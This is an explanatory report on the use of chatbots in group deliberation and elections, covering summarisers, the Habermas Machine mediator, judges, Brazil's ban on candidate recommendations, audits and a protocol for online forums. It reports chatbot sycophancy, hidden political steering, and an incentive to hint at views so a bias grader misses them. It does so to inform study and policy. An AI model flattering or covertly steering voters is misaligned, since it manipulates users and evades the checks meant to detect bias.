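| Mediator | Quiet members get a hearing and opponents find common ground | Pressure to agree replaces argument |
| Judge | A group short of time gets an answer | Members react to a verdict, not to each other |

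A chatbot can easily slip from one role to another. The same chatbot will often answer both a factual question, such as "What has Ames done about rents?", and a request for a judgment, such as "Who would be better on rents?"

### Source of facts

Citizens' assemblies, in which a representative group of ordinary people discusses a public question, often hear from experts first. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, an essay on using language models in such meetings, suggests that a chatbot could be an "expert on tap" for groups that have no experts. Whether this helps depends on how accurate the answers are and when the group gets them.

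No published experiment appears to have given a group an early chatbot answer about a candidate and measured how much the later discussion narrowed. The nearest evidence comes from a study of individuals, *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, in which Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to read documents of mixed reliability and write a reasoned decision on a civic problem. Participants had 10 or 30 minutes and could use a chatbot in the first third of that time, in the last third, throughout or not at all.

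With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays. With 30 minutes, people who started without it did better, and those who had started with it remembered less of the documents. The extra 20 minutes hardly helped people who had the chatbot from the start. Asking a chatbot early may therefore help a group that must decide within minutes but hurt one that has a whole evening.

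*I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026), a study of pairs who held discussions with an AI agent, also favours people talking to each other first. Pairs who could speak without the agent brought up their own ideas and agreed on how to use its contributions. The agent tended to affirm what people said, which made the dominant opinion look stronger than it was. Having a settled view beforehand seemed to help. The paper suggests this may be because people without one had to follow the agent's contributions while trying not to feel outnumbered.

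A chatbot may influence a group even if its members distrust it. Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024), in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, had people answer customer complaints with a version of ChatGPT that used either empathic or formal language. Participants still used some of its language in face-to-face interviews afterwards. In a second experiment, a voice assistant affected the shared vocabulary of teams of three or four and the topics they attended to, even when members reported little trust in it. A forum could therefore reject the candidate a chatbot recommended but still spend its time discussing the qualities the chatbot had listed.

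### Summariser

Few people can read thousands of posts, so a summary may determine which views most members see. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 models summarise public opinion. The researchers collected 1,000 written opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and the other about how AI has changed people's lives. They also asked the writers whether they thought most Americans would disagree with them. A model trained on human ratings then scored how well each summary captured each opinion, on a scale from 0 to 1.

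Every model represented self-described minorities less well than everyone else. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and was about 0.02 on AI. When the researchers split the opinions at random instead, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002. The tariff gap was larger than the 0.07 difference between the overall scores of the best and worst models, so a group could not count on closing it by choosing a better model.

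Part of the gap may come from how people write. Those who thought of themselves as a minority often hedged, with phrases such as "I'm not sure", and vague opinions are hard to summarise. But the researchers also used software to find opinions that were actually unusual, and these scored lower too, by 0.03 to 0.04. Fewer than one in ten people in either group belonged to both. Summaries evidently represent both hesitant people and people with rare arguments less well, for different reasons.

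That is a serious fault in a forum choosing a leader, because the most important post may come from the one person who once worked for the favourite. Asking a second chatbot to check the summary is a weak remedy, since general-purpose models' ratings of summaries never correlated above 0.4 with people's ratings. The specially trained judge reached 0.48, which is still only a moderate correlation, so the measured gaps are approximate.

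A group can also use the online platform Pol.is, which has participants vote on one another's statements and clusters those who vote alike. As *Habermolt* (2026) explains, this produces a map of the disagreement instead of one consensus statement. A minority then appears as its own cluster, though someone still has to read its members' statements to understand their views.

### Mediator: the Habermas Machine

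The best-known experiments on mediation come from Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They built a system at Google DeepMind and named it the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. It works as follows:

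1. About five people each write a private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them.
3. Software counts the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election. The members then rank the leading statements themselves.
4. Each member privately criticises the winning statement, the system writes revised versions, and the members rank those.

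The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. In one of them, a member of each group acted as mediator and was promised a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement over the human's 56% of the time. The human mediators weren't professionals. The machine's statements were also longer (126 words against 105), but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

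Members also moved closer together. Agreement, measured as the percentage of a group on one side minus the percentage on the other, rose by about eight points. If one person in a group of five changes sides and turns a 3–2 split into 4–1, the measure rises by 40 points, so the average effect equals roughly one such switch in every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share that reached unanimity rose from 23% to 39%. People who only read and rated one another's opinions did not converge. But when a human mediator's statement won, the group converged about as much as with the machine, so the procedure may matter more than the AI.

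The machine represented minority opinions better than the summarisers did. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% after members had criticised the draft. Groups of five are much easier to represent than 1,000 people, but the chance to object to a draft probably helped too. Opinion still moved towards the majority more often than away from it. In discussions that began with disagreement, the majority grew in 29–32% of cases and the minority grew in 20–26%.

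Tessler and colleagues then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to resemble the British population. Agreement that the country should try to reduce its prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for easier asylum rules rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The shifts could have come from good arguments or from a slant in the machine's statements. The researchers found no statistically significant link between slanted statements and changes of view, but the estimate pointed towards one, so a modest influence remains possible.

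### Whether agreement is the right target

Of the three purposes, the Habermas Machine is best at giving people a hearing. Members write in private, so no one can shout others down, and the simulated election gives each of them an equal vote. It does less to help them exchange reasons, because they never speak to each other. They can object to a draft, but the machine doesn't check facts, so it may produce a well-written statement of a group's false beliefs.

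*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports several criticisms. Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself, because Habermas did not think people should steer their discussions towards agreement. Palomo Hernández points out that the training data, the target and the method of counting preferences all reflect a view of what deliberation is for. The essay on mediation illustrates this with two counting rules from an earlier version of the system, one that weighted every member's preferences equally and one that counted only the most dissatisfied member's. The two rules can pick different statements from the same opinions, and most participants would not know which one the designers had chosen.

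Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement need not express a single view, since members may endorse it as a fair record of a settled disagreement. This is a good answer for small groups, where the statements were informative. The essay warns that in larger groups, a system that seeks endorsement might produce short, bland statements that nobody objects to. Digital mediation may also build less trust and empathy than meeting in person. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships that democratic participation depends on.

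Choosing a leader raises a further difficulty, because a group can't combine candidates the way it can combine parts of several proposals when it disagrees about the voting age. A mediator could help a forum agree on what the next leader must do, such as hold elections by March, but the members would still have to choose a person.

### Facilitators and coaches since 2024

Later experiments have mostly tried to improve the discussion without having the chatbot write its conclusion. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave 138 groups of three strangers a hiring decision with a correct answer. For each of three candidates, all members saw the same four ratings, and each member saw two more that the others couldn't see. Each member's own information pointed to a different candidate, so a group could identify the best one only by pooling what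 its members knew.

In two-thirds of the groups, a chatbot followed the discussion. It could summarise, prompt a quiet member or argue against an early favourite, but it had no access to the ratings and did not know who the right candidate was. Of these groups, 56.5% unanimously chose the right candidate, compared with 32.6% of groups without a chatbot. Groups did equally well whether the chatbot wrote to everyone or privately to each member, though participants preferred the shared version.

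The gain may not come entirely from better reasoning. The measure counted a group as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate, and groups with a chatbot were much more likely to vote unanimously in general. Some groups may have been counted as correct because the last member gave in. The chatbot that addressed the whole group got people to reveal more private information about the best candidate, but only 2.3 items out of six, up from 1.7. An earlier experiment, *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), also found that a chatbot got groups to share more information but didn't reliably improve their decisions.

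A chatbot can also coach people before a group discussion. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, randomly assigned 1,173 Americans to one of three seven-minute tasks before they discussed a disputed policy in groups. Some talked to a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

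Groups that had used the chatbot then had better discussions, with more developed justifications and more respect for counterarguments. They scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups. If scores follow a bell curve, a chatbot group would outscore a video group about 59% of the time. Writing alone helped much less, and the benefit appeared mainly in groups that disagreed. The same model coached participants and scored the discussions, which could have biased the scores towards the groups it had coached, though a second model and a human check of 108 messages supported the scores. People who used the chatbot also tended to change their opinions before the discussion, while others changed theirs during it. If a chatbot subtly favoured one side, it would therefore influence some opinions before anyone else in the group could object.

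Hostility between parties is another obstacle to deliberation. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment, begun in September 2025, in which 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans discussed an issue of their choice with a chatbot. The chatbot spoke as a member of their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them.

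The researchers measured how much more warmly people felt towards their own party than towards the other, a gap that averaged 47.5 points beforehand. The gap ended up 5.3 points smaller among people who talked to an opponent who agreed with them than among those who talked to an ally who agreed, mostly because the first group felt warmer towards the other party. An ally who disagreed reduced the gap by 3.1 points, but mainly by making people like their own party less. Participants' own positions hardly changed.

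At least four weeks later, nearly all these effects had disappeared. People also found talking to an agreeable ally the most satisfying, so few would probably seek out the other kinds of conversation. The experiment used private conversations, so it doesn't show what happens in a group. At best, it suggests that hearing an opponent say something unexpected might briefly benefit a forum.

### When models speak for the members

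*Habermolt* proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because even with a fast mediator, members must still read, write and come back. This would avoid the 500-hour meeting. But the representatives would have to keep disagreeing as often as the people they represent, and so far they don't. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) gave each model the answer that a real participant had held before a discussion. The human groups reached full agreement 52–57% of the time, and the simulated groups much more often. On a variant of the task, models agreed almost every time, and 74% of the groups agreed on a wrong answer.

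Something similar could happen without any formal plan if many members paste in text from a chatbot. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people and AI agents settle on a description of an abstract shape over 40 rounds. When a third of the players were AI agents, the group agreed less than an all-human group did, yet the agents contributed 61% of the words in the final descriptions. When three-quarters were agents, agreement was strong again, but groups led by agents listed triangles and squares, whereas groups led by people had described a sitting rabbit. The game had no losers and no politics, so it is only weak evidence that a forum full of chatbot text could reach a consensus worded in a way few of its members would have chosen.

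### Judge

The evidence for using a chatbot as a judge is weaker than for the other roles. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, 2026) compared two ways of using an AI's verdict on ten sets of decisions, from fields including medical diagnosis and detecting misinformation. In the first, a person saw the verdict and accepted or rejected it. In the second, a person and an AI judged separately, and another person broke the tie if they disagreed. The second method was more accurate on all ten sets. Berger attributes this to people not being able to tell good advice from bad well enough, though the extra person may also have helped.

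People may also get more from hearing an argument than some models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human and AI judges picked the statement they thought was correct, read a debate and picked again. People corrected themselves, but weaker models did not. Leading chatbots may do better. These tasks, like Berger's, had right answers, while a choice of leader also depends on what people want.

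Enríquez and colleagues would keep AI out of this role altogether. They argue that a model should support people's reasoning without reaching conclusions for them, partly because a single recommendation anchors the deliberation that follows.

### Two forums choosing a leader

Consider two hypothetical online forums, each with several thousand members and one evening to choose an interim leader from six candidates. In the first, a member asks a chatbot who would be best and posts its answer before the debate. In the second, members debate for two hours and then ask several chatbots about disputed claims, but not whom to choose. No experiment has compared forums like these, so the comparison relies on evidence about chatbots in each role.

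The first forum gets some reasons quickly, and members who have never heard of the candidates may learn something. But the reasons are not any member's own, so if someone asks why experience should count for more than honesty, the member who posted the verdict can only ask the chatbot again. The debate also starts with one candidate already favored, and supporters of the other five have to argue against that choice. In the second forum, the reasons come from people who can explain them and may change their minds.

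The verdict may also stop people from speaking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten members know something damaging about the favourite, and each would normally mention it with a probability of 20%. The forum then has a 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%, chance of hearing it. If a confident verdict lowers each person's probability to 5%, that chance falls to 40%. At that same 5%, the forum would still have a 92% chance of hearing a fact that 50 members know. An early verdict is therefore most likely to suppress facts that few people know, which are also the facts a chatbot is least likely to know.

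Members of the first forum can contest the facts in the verdict, but they can't easily contest how the chatbot weighed them. A critic who asks the same question may get a different name, and members may end up trading conflicting screenshots. In the second forum, members contest one claim at a time. According to the Elcano Royal Institute, false reports of vandalism at the Pashupatinath temple spread during the Nepali protests. A chatbot can check a rumour like that if reliable reporting exists. Because models share many errors, members will learn more when the chatbots disagree than when they agree.

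The second forum also has problems. Loud members can dominate the first two hours, and a popular member who announces a favourite early can anchor the group much as a chatbot would. A false claim may win supporters before anyone checks it, and each side will be keener to check its opponents' claims than its own. The second forum also needs time, and the results from Zhi and colleagues suggest that asking the chatbot first might be better if the first forum had ten minutes instead of an evening.

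### Whether a hostile forum needs a neutral judge

The best argument for using a chatbot as judge is that the people available may be distrusted or unprepared. In a large and angry forum, each side distrusts nearly everyone the other trusts. Nepal's forum depended on volunteer moderators who, according to the Elcano Royal Institute, were not prepared for the job. A chatbot isn't related to any candidate and can't become a minister, and it can read every post and answer in seconds. In the Habermas Machine experiments, outside raters also thought the machine's statements were less likely than the human mediators' to express the writer's own opinion. A forum that can't agree on a human judge might accept a chatbot, and a mediocre decision that both sides accept could be better than another night of violence.

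However, a chatbot is not neutral just because it has no personal stake. Its answer can depend on the model's leaning, on who typed the question and on chance, and in a hostile forum each side will try to write the prompt. A chatbot acting as a judge also has to handle challenges to its answers. A sycophantic one may side with whoever argues with it last, but if it never changes its answer, the losing side has no appeal.

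If the forum only needs a neutral way to end a deadlock, drawing lots among the leading candidates would be fairer than asking a chatbot, because nobody can influence the draw by rewording a question. A chatbot is preferable to a lottery only if its judgment is better than chance, and members can't know that without examining its reasons. Doing so means deliberating again, with the chatbot's verdict as one more argument to assess.

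The strongest part of the case is that a large forum needs an impartial moderator, and a moderator doesn't have to say who should lead. Córdova and colleagues' chatbot helped groups choose better without knowing anything about the candidates. A chatbot could call on quiet members, list unanswered objections and report what is known about a rumour, while the members choose the leader by vote. People who distrust one another may still doubt its summaries, but they can correct a bad summary by pointing to the posts it left out.

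## Safeguards for political use

Members of a forum can correct a chatbot's summary by pointing to the posts it left out. A voter filling out a ballot alone has nobody to correct the chatbot, so she depends more on precautions that other people took beforehand or that she takes herself. Each precaution addresses only some failures.

### Official sources for voting information

Companies have done the most about questions on the voting process. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude would show a banner to American users who ask about registration, polling places, election dates or their ballot. The banner links to TurboVote, a service of the non-profit Democracy Works. By October Anthropic was also adding Democracy Works' state-by-state voting details and up-to-date election results to Claude, according to KSTE's *Anthropic To Add Voter Data To Claude AI Before Midterms* (2026). OpenAI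 added Democracy Works' data to ChatGPT, with links to official sites, as well as live vote counts from the Associated Press for elections in the United States and Brazil.

Google has been more cautious with its main product, search. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) found in June that Google's default search still left AI answers out of election results, although Gemini and AI Mode, a chatbot-like version of search, did respond. On its elections page, Google promises direct links to official resources but does not discuss political bias. Bernard found no published election safeguards for Meta's chatbot and no clear elections policy at xAI.

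There is reasonable evidence that using official data helps chatbots avoid wrong and outdated answers about voting rules. In ISD's audit, the most accurate model took 95% of its citations from government sites. CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* reported in August that chatbots were making fewer obvious errors but still gave voters less complete information than state and local sources did.

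Chatbots also need to search the web when a question requires current information. Anthropic found that, on more than 600 questions about the midterm elections, Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 searched 95% of the time. They answered roughly 50 and 30 questions, respectively, without searching.

Redirecting is a minor inconvenience for someone who asks about a deadline, but it doesn't help someone who asks whether to vote for Ames or Brook, because no election office publishes the answer. In a one-week sample, Anthropic found about one request for a choice in every fifty conversations about elections. This estimate is rough because the whole sample of 250,000 conversations contained at most about 25 such requests.

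### Company rules on campaigning

OpenAI does not accept political advertising. It also forbids using its products to create or distribute campaign messages at scale, but lets campaigns use the products for internal briefings, translation and similar work. Anthropic forbids deceptive campaigns, fake content meant to influence politics and false information about voting.

Anthropic tests these rules with 300 harmful requests and 300 legitimate ones. Opus 4.7 handled all of them appropriately, and Sonnet 4.6 handled all but about one. In longer simulations of influence operations, in which a user works towards the goal step by step, Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 90% of the time.

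A chatbot company's usage rules limit what people make with its product, but not what they publish for chatbots to read. A website that poses as local news would break the rules only if its owner had used the product to write it. A better safeguard against planted pages is to list the publisher of each claim in the chatbot's answer. Voters could then discount a candidate's description of himself, though a site that misstates who runs it would still fool them.

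### Refusing to recommend

A developer can make a chatbot refuse to say whom to vote for by training the model to decline, adding an instruction to the system prompt, or putting a filter in front of the model that blocks the question. Refusal, which Brazil has made compulsory, is meant to keep the model's own criteria and errors from influencing people's votes.

TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), issued by Brazil's electoral court in March, bars companies that offer AI systems from ranking, recommending, suggesting or prioritising candidates or parties, even when the user asks. It also forbids any direct or indirect favouring of one side and requires companies to draw up compliance plans. In January, the court's president, Cármen Lúcia, had warned that chatbots could lead to the "contamination" of the October vote, according to The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026).

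*Boca de IA* (2026), an audit by the Brazilian technology institute ITS Rio, tested seven chatbots with the same questions in March, before the rules took effect, and again in May. ITS Rio asked whom to vote for, who would be the best president or governor, and who would be best on crime, health or the economy. To keep earlier conversations from influencing the answers, it opened a new free account on each service and a new conversation for each question.

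| Chatbot | Answers that ranked candidates, March | May |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% |
| Grok | 100% | 82% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% |
| Average | 66% | 78% |

Meta AI accounts for the whole rise in the average. The average for the other six chatbots fell slightly, from 77% to 74%. In March, Meta AI blocked questions about the election every time, but the block disappeared within two months, just as the law began to require it. ITS Rio suggests the change may be explained by Meta's replacement of the underlying model in early April.

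The figures for individual chatbots are imprecise because the May percentages seem to be based on about 11 answers per chatbot, so ChatGPT's rise reflects a single answer. ITS Rio also counted any ordering of candidates as a ranking, even after a refusal. When asked who the best candidate was, Claude declined to recommend anyone, then listed the candidates with their poll standings. Most voters would not call that a recommendation, although it put the front-runners first. Candidates with little support rarely appeared in any chatbot's answers.

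ITS Rio chose this strict reading because the courts had not yet interpreted the rule. Any list has to begin with somebody, so a chatbot could comply only by including everyone in a neutral order, such as a random one. Read literally, the rule also covers a chatbot that matches voters to parties, because a match suggests a party. It makes no exception for matching by a careful, published method, although that is the most defensible kind of advice.

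OECD's entry on the Ekō study shows that recommendations continued in August. A legal ban evidently doesn't produce refusals unless somebody enforces it.

### Legal duties in Europe and the United States

The European Union's AI Act sets strict duties for high-risk systems, including any system whose intended purpose is to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. The intended purpose is what the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A chatbot that a campaign built to win votes would therefore count as high-risk. Anthropic and OpenAI, however, present their chatbots as general assistants and promise political neutrality, so on a plain reading Claude and ChatGPT fall outside this category, even when a user gets them to choose a leader or candidate.

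The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, argues that the high-risk requirements, such as those on accuracy and consistency, should extend to AI systems that give voting advice. It did not rule that any company had broken the law.

The best argument for the authority's view is that bad advice harms a voter equally whether or not the company meant to give it. But the act's wording weighs against that view. Providers must plan for foreseeable misuse only if their system is already classed as high-risk, and misuse alone does not make a system high-risk.

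Relying on the intended purpose also creates a bad incentive, because a company that openly builds a voting adviser may have to document its data, keep logs and arrange human oversight, while one whose general chatbot gives casual advice may avoid all of this. Experiments with voting advice applications show that a ranking can both inform voters and influence them, which weakens any argument by the makers of a matching tool that it only informs.

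None of the high-risk duties applies to such systems yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment to the act, in force since July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. France is due to elect a president in spring 2027, several months before the duties apply.

In the United States, no federal law appears to specifically forbid a chatbot from recommending a candidate. OpenAI supports two bills in Congress on AI and elections. One would ban knowingly distributing deceptive AI-generated material about federal candidates, and the other would have a federal commission write voluntary guidelines for election offices. Neither would affect a chatbot's honest answer to a voter who asks whom to vote for. A ban like Brazil's would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects political speech, and courts have not settled how far that protection extends to a chatbot's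 output.

### Whether refusal is the safest policy

A chatbot that refuses to recommend candidates can't recommend the same wrong one to thousands of voters, and its maker doesn't have to decide what makes a good leader. Refusal also fits the current evidence, since no company has shown that its chatbot gives good advice in most of the contests on a ballot.

However, refusing to give a name removes only the most visible kind of bias, and users can get around refusals by rewording their questions. Suppose 400 of 1,000 people who ask for a name reword the question until they get one. A company that assumes its product doesn't give recommendations has little reason to test how good those 400 are. Anthropic's published examples of election tests include requests for misinformation and campaign material, but none from a voter trying to decide how to vote.

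Refusals by the more careful companies could send voters, including some of the 600, to the less careful ones. Bernard notes that the San Francisco Standard found xAI's chatbot would readily endorse candidates.

When chatbots refuse to give voting advice, the people who know the least about politics may lose the most. Tech Policy Press' *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters* points out that party platforms and similar sources take some political knowledge to use, whereas a chatbot can start from whatever the user knows and answer basic questions without judging her. Anthropic found that users were much more likely to want help deciding on judicial races and ballot measures, where a refusal may leave a voter with little information beyond the names on the ballot.

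The German matching test allows a rough comparison between advising voters and refusing to. Among 100 voters like those in the test, Gemini's advice would have given about 12 a worse match than their actual vote and more than 50 a better one. Refusing would have prevented the worse matches but also the better ones. This comparison counts each voter separately and leaves out the advice's tilt towards the AfD. Someone who cares mainly about individual voters could accept that limitation, while someone who cares about the overall result would want the tilt corrected first.

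The Dutch test, by contrast, supports refusal. Its chatbots hardly ever matched Christian Democrat profiles with their party, so those voters would have lost nothing if the chatbots had refused to advise them. Refusal is thus the better policy where a chatbot's matches are poor or nobody has checked them. One or the other is currently true of most local contests, which are also where voters most want help.

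Instead of refusing all requests for voting advice, a chatbot can ask what matters to the user before naming any candidate. This keeps the chatbot from supplying its own idea of a good leader and gives an uninformed voter somewhere to start. It makes sense only if the chatbot can then reliably match candidates to the user's criteria.

Bernard observes that when Anthropic and OpenAI measure bias, they count a model's refusal to discuss some political topics as a fault. A chatbot complies with Brazilian law if it refuses to rank candidates, so a company that also serves Brazil has to teach its model to discuss every candidate without putting any of them first.

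### Matching by a published rule

A checked database of positions, which Yamil Velez would prefer election tools to use, could be combined with the kind of formula that voting advice applications publish. That would leave the language model with a smaller job:

1. The voter describes in her own words what she cares about.
2. The model turns the description into positions and importance ratings, and shows them to her for correction.
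3. An ordinary program compares them with the verified positions by a published formula.
4. The model explains the result, including the runner-up, any missing positions and what would reverse the order.

The fourth step matters when a match is close. In the invented match between parties A and B, A won by two points. The two would tie if the voter lowered the importance she gave to taxes from 3 to 1, or to climate from 2 to 1. A voter who learns this can ask herself how sure she is of those ratings. Seeing only the winning party's name would not prompt her to do so.

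This design addresses the bias towards prominent parties and most factual errors about positions, and it lets critics recalculate any match. The BallotBot study and the experiment with Ballotpedia's data support the use of verified sources, but neither shows how well a model performs the second step. If the model wrongly infers from the word "churchgoing" that a voter wants lower taxes, the formula will calculate her match using a position she doesn't hold.

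Verifying candidates' positions takes the most work. Covering the 61 candidates for governor of California on 30 statements would mean verifying 1,830 positions. At ten minutes each, that is 305 hours, not counting time spent on candidates' disputes. Many candidates for local office will have no recorded position on most of the statements. Someone also has to choose the statements, and a list with five on immigration and one on housing will favour parties whose supporters agree about immigration.

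### Criteria and opinions in the open

If a user wants a ranking, the chatbot can state its criteria and how much each counted. For example, Brook might come first on administrative experience and Ames on support from other parties. The user can then reject a criterion she doesn't care about. A chatbot that has its own view on a disputed policy can label it as a view and give the best case for the other side.

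The criterion a chatbot gives for ranking candidates may not be the one that produced the ranking. If the stated criterion is experience, the user can check by telling the chatbot to ignore experience and rank the candidates again. If the order stays the same, experience probably didn't decide the first ranking. One repetition isn't conclusive, since the order can also change by chance.

Disclosure addresses hidden steering, which Pradhan and colleagues found to be common. But it may not help much, because persuasion also works when it is disclosed, and a voter who had no opinion may adopt one just because the chatbot mentioned it.

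Companies also have a reason not to teach their models to disclose political views. Under OpenAI's test for bias, a model would lose marks for every view it stated openly, but would lose them for hinting at a view only if the grader noticed the uneven coverage. OpenAI does say that ChatGPT shouldn't conceal relevant facts or viewpoints to nudge a user in a particular direction. That rule covers hinting, but users still have to guess whether the model has a political leaning.

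### Asking without identity or memory

A voter can reduce sycophancy by leaving out who she is and whom she likes. "Rents matter most to me, then buses" is enough for the chatbot to match her with a candidate. Adding "I'm a nurse and a lifelong Democrat, and I've always liked Brook" would also reveal what she may want to hear. She can also switch off memory or use a temporary chat, if the product has one, so that remarks from earlier chats don't affect which newspapers the chatbot cites.

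The evidence for this is fairly good, at least on how the models respond. Fu et al. and Hagar both compared answers with and without personal details, the same change a voter would make, and found that the details affected the answers.

Commercial products give users less control than Hagar had, because companies rarely show users which notes the software selects for a question or how it words those notes for the model. A user who deletes one note can't be sure what else the model received.

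Voters who leave out personal details also leave out useful ones. A tenant with a disability may need to mention it to learn which candidate would keep the lifts working in her building. The practical rule is to include circumstances that affect what a voter needs from a candidate and omit labels that only suggest which side the voter is on. Sharing less also protects privacy. Rikki Powers, the Baltimore voter who uploaded his blank ballot to Claude, told The New York Times that he would never tell an AI how he had voted, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported.

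### Several models and reversed wordings

Rewording a question and asking it again can expose several faults. A voter who wants to know whether Ames or Brook would do more about rents can ask four versions of the question, each in a new chat. Two are neutral, one naming Ames first and the other Brook. In the third she claims to lean towards Ames, and in the fourth towards Brook.

| Pattern in the answers | Likely explanation |
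|---|---|
| The name follows her stated leaning | Sycophancy |
| The name follows the order of the candidates | Sensitivity to wording |
| The name changes without a pattern | Chance |
| All four answers give the same name | Good evidence for it, or the model's own preference |

Suppose a voter who wants a rent cap asks a chatbot four times which of two candidates best fits her priorities, and it names Ames each time. Four answers are too few to rule out chance. If the model picked at random, all four answers would match one time in eight, and six would match one time in 32. The voter can also change her stated priorities to test whether the answer depends on them. If she replaces the rent cap with low property taxes and the chatbot still names Ames, it probably isn't using her criteria.

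Asking a second company's model the same question adds some protection, but less than it seems to, because models share many errors. Opening the sources is the only way to find out whether several matching answers come from one outdated web page.

This check takes time, because four wordings on three chatbots make 12 answers for one question about one contest. Few voters will do this for a county judge, and those who would probably need the help least. A chatbot company has more resources than a voter, and could run the reversed wordings automatically and show the user when its own answers conflict.

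### Warnings to users

Regulators and researchers have mostly told voters to be careful, as the Dutch authority did in 2025. In April 2026, after a Danish test of several leading chatbots, Stephanie Brandl of the University of Copenhagen encouraged people to use language models "critically and with caution", according to the university's *Researchers* (2026). Companies also add warnings, and Bernard notes that Anthropic's sample banner includes a warning that Claude's information may be out of date.

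Warnings are easy to add, and they address users' overconfidence in fluent answers. Strong warnings of bias have made a model less persuasive, but warnings about sycophancy have not reliably reduced a chatbot's effect on people.

A general warning also applies equally to good and bad answers. Suppose a chatbot gives 80 voters in 100 a good match and the other 20 a bad one. If a warning makes half of each group ignore the answer, 10 voters avoid bad advice and 40 lose good advice. A specific warning, such as "I found no statement by Brook about buses since 2023," works better because it shows the voter which part of the answer to check and can leave her confidence in the rest unchanged.

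Advising people to avoid chatbots altogether for political information conflicts with many voters' plans. In a February 2026 poll that Metaxa and Engler cite, 39% of American voters said they were very or somewhat likely to use chatbots to learn about candidates or elections.

### Repeated outside audits

A voter can't detect a change that affects everyone's answers, such as a new instruction in a system prompt, but outside monitors can if they were already asking the same questions before the change. Metaxa and Engler stress that nobody can question last month's chatbot, so an investigation that begins after a scandal has no earlier answers to compare with. Their system, AI Watchman, sends questions on hundreds of topics every week. ITS Rio needed only two rounds of testing to detect that Meta AI's block on election questions had broken down.

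There are two main ways to run an audit. ITS Rio used the real products through new accounts, so it saw what a new user would see but could only guess why the chatbots answered as they did. Hagar's TRACE software can identify causes, but it isn't the product voters use. An audit programme could use the first method to detect changes and the second to look for explanations.

Useful audits need many more questions than most have included. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 10% to 20%, researchers need about 200 answers per round for each combination of chatbot, language and contest. With seven chatbots, two languages and ten contests, that comes to 28,000 answers a round. Chatbots' memory adds to the problem, because an audit that uses new accounts can't show how a chatbot answers someone who has used it for two years.

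Companies can lower these costs by publishing their tests, as Anthropic has done with its even-handedness prompts, and by giving researchers access. Anthropic is also working with three outside organisations on a review of free expression that includes political conversations. But drawing on two decades of research on social media, Metaxa and Engler warn against relying on companies for data, because a company can stop cooperating when the results embarrass it.

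Audits are useful because they make the other safeguards believable. There is little reason to trust a promise to refuse, match fairly or remain neutral if nobody checks it. Audits don't help a voter who gets a bad answer between audits, however.

### A protocol for a group choosing a leader

A group like the Nepali forum can't wait for a law or an audit, but it can decide, before anyone posts an answer, how its members will use chatbots. The protocol below combines the safeguards with what is known about group discussion. No experiment appears to have tested it as a whole.

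| Step | Failure it prevents | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agree on what the leader must do | The chatbot supplies the criteria | Untested |
| 2. List every nominee in random order | The person typing leaves out a rival, or fame sets the order | Untested |
| 3. Debate without a chatbot | An early verdict anchors the group and keeps people quiet | Tested on individuals and pairs, untested in forums |
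| 4. Put disputed claims to several chatbots in new chats without memory, in wordings from both camps | Sycophancy, loaded questions, personalised sources and chance | Parts tested on models, untested in groups |
| 5. Open the sources and name their publishers | Planted, partisan or outdated pages mislead the group | Untested in groups |
| 6. Have a chatbot summarise the objections, then let members add what it missed | Minority views disappear | Similar method tested in groups of about five |
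| 7. Vote in secret, with a run-off and lots to break a tie | The chatbot becomes the judge | Untested against a chatbot's verdict |
| 8. Publish the prompts, full replies and vote count | Errors and selective screenshots go unnoticed | Untested |

The first step should produce a specific goal, such as "hold elections by March and stay out of them". Members can then argue about whether a nominee would do this, instead of whether she is a good leader in general. A specific goal also gives them a reason to ignore a chatbot that praises a nominee's charisma.

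The fourth step needs the most organisation. If somebody claims that one nominee took money from a property developer, a supporter and an opponent each write a question about it, and volunteers put both questions to three chatbots, which makes six replies. Ten disputed claims would produce 60 replies. Reading them at two minutes each would take one person two hours, but 12 volunteers could finish in ten minutes. The volunteers should report a claim as unverified if the chatbots have no reliable source for it, even if all six replies agree and sound confident.

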